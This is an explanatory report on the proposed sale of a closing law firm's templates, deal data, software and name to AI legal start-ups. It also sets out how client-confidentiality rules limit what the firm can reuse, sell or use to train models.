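Crosby hasn't explained its plans. The merger templates and drafts it wants are reportedly not specific to any client. If Crosby uses them to move into bigger deals, the Weil name could also help, because a general counsel who has never heard of Crosby has probably heard of Weil and might at least take a call.

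It is hard to say how long that would last. Clients hired Weil for lawyers such as Aiello and Barr, and may feel misled if they call Weil's old number and reach a contract-review service. The name also now reminds people of a collapse. I think it would help Crosby get introductions for a year or two, but would be worth much less after that unless Crosby also hired many of Weil's lawyers.

Scissero already has its own database of contract clauses, market practice and negotiating strategies, and Strasser thinks adding Weil's data could speed up its work on automated drafting and negotiation. It also wants to build a transactional practice around former Weil lawyers, and has talked to a few private equity firms about financing it. Scissero has bought from a company in trouble before. In December 2025 it bought the managed legal services business of Robin AI, a legal technology company that had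 failed to raise money.

Scissero is also considering buying an AI tool developed using Weil's transaction data, instead of the data itself, according to Johansson. A lawyer using such a tool might learn that 5% is a typical fee without seeing any of the 40 contracts behind the number. That could make the sale easier, since it is unclear how much of the underlying data the committee is allowed to sell.

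Nic Vetta, a former Latham lawyer, founded Vetta, which works for clients in private equity, one of Weil's strongest practice areas. As a new firm, Vetta has few precedent documents of its own. If its lawyers need a shareholders' agreement for an investment in a family company, they must start from a public example, a draft by a general-purpose AI model or something a colleague remembers. A set of Weil's model documents would save them much of that work. It would probably be worth less to Kirkland, which has plenty of its own.

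None of the three has said whether it wants BenchMark or the rest of LASER's code. Software like this is harder to take over than a set of documents. The buyer would need to run it, keep the court records up to date and find someone who understands how it works. Many of the people who understand it have left. LawFuel similarly says that litigation tools depend on the lawyers who know how to use them. None of the three has a large litigation practice that would make the effort worthwhile.

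Weil could add each new deal to DealVision360 while the firm was open, but a buyer gets a copy that stops in 2026. If the typical fee for failed financing rises to 6% by 2028, the old 5% figure will mislead the buyer's lawyers unless they have enough deals of their own to correct it. Past negotiations remain useful for longer as examples of how lawyers argue, so the data may keep more of their value for training an AI model than for advising clients on current terms.

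### Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data

Nobody has published a price for Weil's data. LawFuel's nearest comparison is the sale of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American budget airline. Google won the bankruptcy auction for that data in August 2026 with a $10 million bid. Mercor, the company that helped Harvey find experts to train its legal model, had offered $7.5 million.

The assets on offer included business data, software code, emails and IT support tickets, according to 董. Another bidder was micro1, which worked with Crosby on its contract negotiation benchmark.

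Old support tickets may be good material for AI systems that do office work. A ticket might begin with a boarding-gate printer that won't work and end, five messages later, with the setting that fixed it. That gives an AI developer a realistic problem, the steps people took and a way to tell whether they succeeded. Public websites contain far fewer records of this kind because companies keep them private. Google may not have bought the data for this purpose, but this use would explain why two suppliers of AI training data also wanted it.

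Selling Weil's data for $10 million would bring in less than two days of the firm's 2025 revenue, or a little less than two average equity partners earned that year. The sale would make little difference to the creditors. It would be a big purchase for Crosby, equal to more than a tenth of all the money it has raised.

The Spirit price is a weak guide to what Weil's data would fetch. An airline's emails mostly concern its own business, while a law firm's most interesting files concern its clients, who have a say in what happens to them. If a buyer can have only the templates and playbooks, it gets a much smaller and less revealing collection than Google did.

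The likely buyers are different too. Google can use examples of office work in products it sells to companies in every industry, so it can afford to pay for a small improvement. Merger drafts help mainly with mergers, but they record highly paid work that is hard to imitate, so a page of Weil's drafts could easily be worth more than a page of Spirit's tickets.

Spirit's data also went to auction, where the price depends heavily on the second-highest bidder. Google's bid shows it was willing to pay at least $10 million, and it might have gone much higher if Mercor had. Without competition from Mercor and micro1, it might have won with a far lower bid. The three firms interested in Weil want different things, with only some overlap. If only one of them wants the brand, it has little reason to offer much for it.

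Weil's committee could try to make up for this by selling the data more than once, since a copy costs almost nothing to make. In a hypothetical case where one buyer would pay $10 million to be the only owner, but three would each pay $4 million for a copy that the others also had, the committee would earn $12 million by selling three copies. It can't do this with the trademark, because the name is of little use to a firm if two others also have it.

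### Who hasn't bid

No large law firm has publicly joined the bidding, although several could easily outspend the three AI firms. A&O Shearman has committed $1.1 billion to AI over five years, according to PYMNTS. A price of $10 million would be about 2% of Kirkland's platform budget.

Large firms have tried to recruit Weil's people instead. This makes sense because a partner brings clients who pay fees from the first month, and knowledge that may never have been in the files. The firms may also think Weil's documents would add little to their own. A private offer is still possible, and a firm that already has thousands of similar contracts is a poor judge of what they're worth to a start-up that has none. Still, the firms that know this kind of material best have shown no public interest in buying it.

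### How a sale might happen

Because Weil is trying to wind down without going to court, its committee can probably negotiate with buyers privately. If the firm went into bankruptcy, a judge would normally have to approve the sale, and other bidders could come forward, as they did for Spirit. That might raise the price, but it would also let clients object publicly.

The committee has to get as much as it can for the assets, and waiting is risky. Deal terms go out of date, and the staff who know where everything is will find other jobs. Weil's name will probably fade once its former clients have settled in at Gibson Dunn, Kirkland and Skadden. But the committee also has to work out what it is allowed to sell, because a mistake could lead to client claims that would cost far more than $10 million. On 26 November, four weeks after Crosby's letter, LawFuel reported that the committee still held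 the tools Weil had built.

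## What client confidentiality lets a firm reuse or sell

Much of what makes a law firm's documents useful to an AI system came from its clients, and lawyers must keep clients' information confidential. Kirkland can still reuse much of its past work inside the firm if it controls who can see each document. Weil's wind-down committee is in a harder position, because the material it can sell without clients' permission reveals the least about real negotiations.

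### What the duty covers

Rule 1.6(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their own, forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's representation. The main exceptions are disclosures the client agrees to after a proper explanation ("informed consent") and those the lawyer has to make to do the work, such as sending the client's offer to the other side.

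The ABA's definition of confidential information covers even facts in public records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*. Strictly speaking, a lawyer who wins a trial in open court needs the client's permission to discuss it with a reporter. Law professor Lara Bazelon defends this rule in ABA Journal's *Lawyers have enhanced duty of confidentiality when engaging in public commentary*, arguing that a lawyer is the client's advocate, not a neutral commentator. Another commentator, Murphy, thinks the definition is much too broad.

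New York, where Weil was based and Crosby practises, defines confidential information more narrowly. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) limits it to information that is protected by legal privilege, that would probably embarrass or harm the client if disclosed, or that the client has asked the lawyer to keep confidential. The definition ordinarily excludes a lawyer's legal knowledge and anything generally known in the client's trade, though a fact isn't "generally known" just because it is in a public file.

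New York is stricter than the Model Rules, which generally allow a lawyer to use one client's information for another if the first client isn't worse off. New York's Rule 1.6 bars a lawyer from using confidential information to benefit herself or anyone else, including another client. If a client secretly plans to develop some land, the lawyer can't advise a second client to buy the plot next door, even if she never explains why and the first client loses nothing.

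This difference matters to Kirkland, which has large offices in Chicago and New York. Illinois broadly follows the Model Rules. For work outside court, New York usually applies the rules of the state where a lawyer mainly practises, so two Kirkland partners could use the same AI tool under different rules. The firm would probably do best to build the tool to meet the stricter state's rules.

### Privilege, and why the duty lasts

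Privilege is a rule of evidence that stops a court from forcing a lawyer or client to disclose their private communications about legal advice. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality applies outside court as well, and it covers information from any source. If a client emails its lawyer that it would pay up to $450 million for a company, the email is both privileged and confidential. If a banker outside the deal tells the lawyer that the client's biggest customer is about to leave, the conversation probably isn't privileged, but the lawyer still has to keep it confidential. So Weil's committee can't clear a document for sale just by showing that it isn't privileged.

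Model Rule 1.9(c) permanently bars lawyers from revealing a former client's information, because clients would tell their lawyers much less if confidentiality ended with the work. Lawyers may still use the information if this doesn't disadvantage the client. New York's Rule 1.9(c) has similar wording, but under the state bar's commentary, the ban on using current clients' information to benefit others also covers former clients. The courts adopted New York's rules but not the commentary, so lawyers have some room to argue that this ban doesn't extend to former clients.

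Rule 1.9(c) also binds lawyers whose "present or former firm" represented the client. Weil's closure therefore doesn't release any of its lawyers from this duty, even for matters they never worked on. They also can't avoid it by having a consultant hand over the files, because New York's Rule 8.4 forbids lawyers to break the rules through someone else.

### What Kirkland can reuse

Lawyers have always used what they learn from one client in their work for the next. New York allows this because it doesn't treat the legal knowledge they build up in practice as client information. Lawyers in the same firm may also share information about clients in the course of the firm's work, unless a client has restricted that information to particular lawyers. A searchable collection of past contracts is therefore acceptable in principle, but it is less clear what a lawyer may do with the results when working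 for another client.

Suppose Kirkland once helped a fund manager, Alder, persuade a pension fund to accept a 1.8% annual fee by offering it the chance to invest directly in some deals. A year later, Kirkland represents another manager, Birch, in negotiations with the same pension fund. (All three are invented.) Kirkland's AI tool could safely reuse the wording of Alder's fee clause if it contains no facts about Alder. The tool could also show Birch's lawyer that large pension funds usually get a discount, if that pattern is drawn from many funds. But if it showed her what this pension fund accepted from Alder, she would probably need Alder's consent to use the information. The disclosure could well hurt Alder, which may be competing with Birch for the pension fund's money.

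Private facts about particular investors and companies are the most valuable part of Kirkland's records, but also the part it is least free to reuse.

### The ABA's guidance on AI

In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee concluded that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter its information into a "self-learning" AI tool, which keeps what lawyers enter and draws on it in later answers. The committee said a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. It was concerned that, even if only one firm uses the tool, it could reveal one client's information to a lawyer working for another client, who might then pass it on without realising where it came from.

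Kirkland's fund formation tool, which is supposed to improve with use, seems close to what the committee had in mind. Whether Kirkland needs consent depends on what the tool keeps. The argument for asking is weak if the tool saves only improved wording with no facts about the client, but strong if it saves each investor's request and the manager's reply. Kirkland hasn't said which it does.

ABA opinions are advisory, and state and local bars give their own advice. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5, issued in August 2024, told lawyers to get client consent before entering confidential information into systems that share it with third parties. A tool that Kirkland runs on its own computers could avoid that problem but still leak one client's information into work for another.

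New York's definition of informed consent requires the lawyer to explain the material risks and reasonable alternatives. Kirkland would probably have to tell clients what its tool stores, who could see the results, and whether the firm would still do the work if they refused consent.

### Clients' own rules

Many large companies send their law firms written instructions, called outside counsel guidelines. These traditionally cover bills and staffing, and many now also restrict the use of AI. New York's rules give these instructions force by letting a client make information confidential on request, limit it to named lawyers and demand extra security. If a bank forbids its law firm to train AI on the bank's documents, the firm has to leave them out, even if they look harmless.

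Clients have little reason to let a firm train its AI tool on their documents, because each client benefits from the use of other clients' documents but gains much less by contributing its own. The banks that want lower fees because of AI could also refuse to let their documents be used to improve it. A firm might have to offer a discount in return for consent, and a client with an unusual negotiating strategy should probably still refuse.

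### Barriers between matters

Kirkland also has to maintain ethical walls between matters, and its hiring of Ramona Nee's group from Weil makes them more pressing. Suppose one of those lawyers advised the seller of a company, and Kirkland's client is now suing that seller over the sale. If the lawyer learned anything important to the lawsuit, New York's rules generally let Kirkland keep the case without the seller's consent only if it promptly walls the lawyer off, tells its staff about the wall, gives the lawyer no share of the fee and notifies the seller in writing.

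With retrieval, a firm can enforce a wall by checking each lawyer's permissions before the software searches. Kirkland's tool would have to block the new lawyer from the lawsuit's files and keep anything she enters about the old sale from reaching the lawyers on the case.

Fine-tuning a model on a client's drafts would make it much harder for Kirkland to let one lawyer draw on them and not another, because every user gets answers from the same weights. The firm could train a separate model for each practice, leave out sensitive matters, or use only templates and examples that its lawyers write for the purpose.

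A model trained on thousands of contracts probably has only a small chance of repeating any one ordinary contract, but it is more likely to repeat unusual clauses and passages that appear many times. New York requires lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent leaks, and they may weigh the sensitivity of the information against the cost and inconvenience of further protection. Fine-tuning on a carefully selected set of old contracts could meet that standard, but using drafts from a current hostile takeover would be very hard to defend.

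A shared tool could also prevent Kirkland from taking some future work. If a partner leaves and takes a client with her, New York lets the old firm act against that client only if none of its remaining lawyers knows, or "has accessed", confidential information that matters to the new case. If the tool has shown passages from the client's files to 30 lawyers in their search results, the client could cite any of those lawyers as grounds for objecting. Kirkland would at least need good logs to show which lawyers saw what.

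### What Weil's committee can sell

Weil's committee has to decide what it can offer Crosby and the other AI law firms. Mathias Strasser of Scissero wants to assess each kind of material separately and get client consent where necessary, according to LawFuel. He hopes to buy some of the material, but his approach is sound. The table applies it to seven kinds of asset.

| Asset | Who has a claim | Is client consent needed? | Is removing names enough? |
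|---|---|---|---|
| Blank templates | Weil, unless a client bargained for ownership | Usually not | Usually, after a check for leftover facts |
| Playbooks | Weil, or a client if the playbook sets out its own positions | Only for a client's own playbook | For general playbooks |
| Aggregated deal statistics | Weil | Not if each figure covers many deals | Only if nobody can work out a single deal |
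| Negotiated drafts | The client, and often the other side under a secrecy agreement | Yes | Rarely |
| Client files | The client | Yes | No |
| Software | Weil and its suppliers | Not if it contains no client data | No, the data itself has to go |
| The name | Weil | No | Not relevant, but the buyer can't mislead clients |

Weil's creditors also have a claim on the proceeds of anything the committee sells. Weil probably owns the copyright in much of what its lawyers wrote, but confidentiality can still bar it from showing that work to anyone.

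Templates are the easiest material to sell, but lawyers often make them from real contracts, and facts about the client can remain in an odd definition or a hidden comment. The committee needs someone to read each template. The material Crosby wants is reportedly not specific to any client. That is plausible for the merger templates, but a draft from a real negotiation is specific to a client unless somebody has largely rewritten it.

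BenchMark, Weil's tool for studying judges, uses public court records, so it looks fairly safe to sell. But a litigator's saved searches could reveal which arguments a client plans to make. Before selling the software, the committee would have to delete those searches and check that its suppliers allow the transfer.

### One merger agreement

In a hypothetical deal, Weil represented a private equity firm that bought an Ohio maker of dental scanners for $412 million in March 2024. The seller wanted a fee of 7% of the price if the buyer's financing fell through. The buyer offered 4%, and they settled on 6%. Because both sides are private, they never published the contract.

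Client confidentiality lets Weil sell the blank merger form its associate started from and a general playbook that advises buyers to aim for 5%. If the private equity firm had its own playbook, which allowed Weil to go up to 7% for a company the client badly wanted, Weil would need the client's consent to sell that playbook.

The signed contract is harder to anonymize. The committee could replace the names with "Buyer" and "Company", but the contract would still contain the price, the date, the type of business and the factory addresses. Someone who bought the data could probably identify the deal from a local news story.

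Even much vaguer information would quickly narrow down which deal it was. Weil says its corporate lawyers advised on more than 3,100 deals in five years. If one in 20 involved medical equipment, that would be about 155 deals, or about eight per quarter. If one in ten of those had a price between $400 million and $450 million, fewer than one per quarter would remain on average. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes they are independent. A deal-terms database can hold far more than three facts about each deal. LawSites' *New Product from Litera Uses Gen AI to Create Database* (2024) describes software that extracts some 300 data points from a law firm's closing documents.

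Under New York's guidance, a lawyer may discuss a client's situation as a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out who the client is. The lawyer also may not disclose anything that could reasonably lead someone to confidential information. Removing the names from the scanner contract would therefore not be enough.

The drafts would do the most damage. They show that the private equity firm opened at 4% and accepted 6%, which would be useful to anyone selling it a company next year. The committee could delete the price, the date and everything about scanners, but a model trained on the result would learn less. For instance, it couldn't learn that the buyer accepted a higher fee because the seller took responsibility for an old product recall.

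Statistics are safer if they cover enough deals. Weil has already published some in *Professional Services* (2025), which uses DealVision360 to compare deal terms in that industry with those in others. The committee could argue that selling similar figures is no different. Selling the database itself, with one row for each deal, would be very different.

Averages can also reveal a single deal's fee. If the average fee for 40 deals is 5.0% and rises to 5.1% when Weil adds one more, the new deal's fee must be 9.1%. Anyone who knows which deal Weil added can then work out its fee. The committee could prevent this by publishing only ranges, or by leaving out categories with just a few deals.

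Johansson reported Scissero's idea of buying a tool developed from Weil's transaction data. Such a tool needs the same scrutiny. It may need no consent if it only reports typical terms across large groups, but if it contains a model fine-tuned on the drafts, the model might repeat parts of them. The committee should have someone try to extract client information from the tool before any sale.

### Asking the clients

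The committee could ask clients for permission, but the clients would have little to gain. If Weil's data sold for the $10 million that Google bid for Spirit's, and the committee gave all of it to the clients behind those 3,100 deals, they would get about $3,200 per deal. Deciding whether to agree could easily cost a client that much in its general counsel's staff time. The other side in a deal may also have to consent if the drafts contain its secrets, as a seller's draft list of customers and lawsuits would.

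Hiring Weil's lawyers avoids much of this trouble. A former Weil partner can't tell Crosby what the private equity firm paid, but she can use her legal skill and general experience to write realistic practice negotiations, like those in Crosby's benchmark. Writing them would be slower than buying thousands of drafts, but she wouldn't need any client's permission if she invented the facts. She could also explain why each side made concessions.

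### Clients' rights to their files

Clients also have a right to much of what is in the files. In *Sage Realty v. Proskauer Rose* (1997), New York's highest court held that a former client who owes no fees can presumptively see the firm's whole file on its matter, including drafts and notes. The firm can hold back papers that it must keep secret for someone else and some internal ones, such as a lawyer's first impressions of the case.

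Those internal notes could be the best training material, but a firm's right to keep a note from the client doesn't let the firm sell it. A note that says the private equity firm would go up to 7% is confidential even if its author wrote it only for a colleague.

Weil must also give departing clients the papers they are entitled to. It may keep copies, but the committee must then pay to store and protect them. Once Weil no longer needs a file for legal or insurance reasons, destroying it may be cheaper and safer than preparing it for sale.

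### Unfinished work and the sale of a practice

The committee can't make up for this by charging for the work that partners take with them. *In re Thelen* (2014) concerned a law firm that had dissolved in 2008. Its bankruptcy trustee wanted the profits that former partners' new firms had made by finishing matters billed by the hour. New York's highest court ruled that those matters didn't belong to the old firm, partly because clients can change lawyers whenever they like.

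Under the ruling, Gibson Dunn will probably owe Weil nothing for future hourly work by Jonathon Soler's group. The group includes 23 partners and joins Gibson Dunn on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Weil Gotshal Diaspora Tracker* (2026). Weil can still collect fees for work its lawyers did before they left. The ruling benefits clients and departing partners but leaves creditors with less, which gives the committee more reason to sell whatever else it can.

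New York's Rule 1.17 lets a firm that is closing sell its practice to other lawyers. The seller and buyer have to write to every client, and a client that doesn't object within 90 days generally counts as having agreed to transfer its file. The rule is designed for a buyer that takes over the clients' legal work. To get Weil's documents this way, Crosby would have to offer to take on the whole practice, including the mergers and bankruptcies. Weil would also have to choose a buyer competent to do the work.

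Even then, a client's silence would let Crosby hold the file as the client's new lawyer, but not use it to train a model for other clients. According to the state bar's commentary, "Clients are not commodities that can be purchased and sold at will." Rule 1.17 doesn't apply to a sale of tangible assets, so the committee can sell its servers without writing to anyone, but it has to remove the client information first.

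### Whether Crosby could trade as Weil

Crosby probably couldn't call itself Weil Gotshal and otherwise stay the same. Model Rule 7.1 bars lawyers from making false or misleading statements about their services, including in their firm's name. American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* lists the ABA's separate rule on names, Rule 7.5, as deleted, but New York still has its own Rule 7.5.

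Law firms often use the names of dead partners. Weil, founded in 1931, has no living founders. The ABA accepts the practice when a firm is a real successor to the one it is named after, because clients then get roughly what the name suggests. A company that hired "Weil Gotshal" for a merger and got Crosby's contract reviewers would have good reason to feel deceived, even if Crosby had bought the trademark.

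Crosby would have a better case if it hired a large group of Weil's deal lawyers and they kept working for their old clients. But the largest groups are going to Gibson Dunn and Kirkland, which could make the same claim with more justification.

American courts generally don't recognise the sale of a trademark without the goodwill of the business behind it, meaning the reputation that brings customers back. If Crosby used the Weil name for a very different service, a competitor could argue that the sale was invalid. Crosby might try to buy the goodwill as well, but Rule 1.17 treats a law firm's goodwill as part of its practice, which only lawyers and law firms can buy. That would allow Crosby's law firm to buy it, but not the separate technology company that raised its money from investors.

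Crosby could more safely put the name on a product. It might sell a "Weil collection" of merger forms, for example, and state clearly that the old firm has closed and that its lawyers are not involved.
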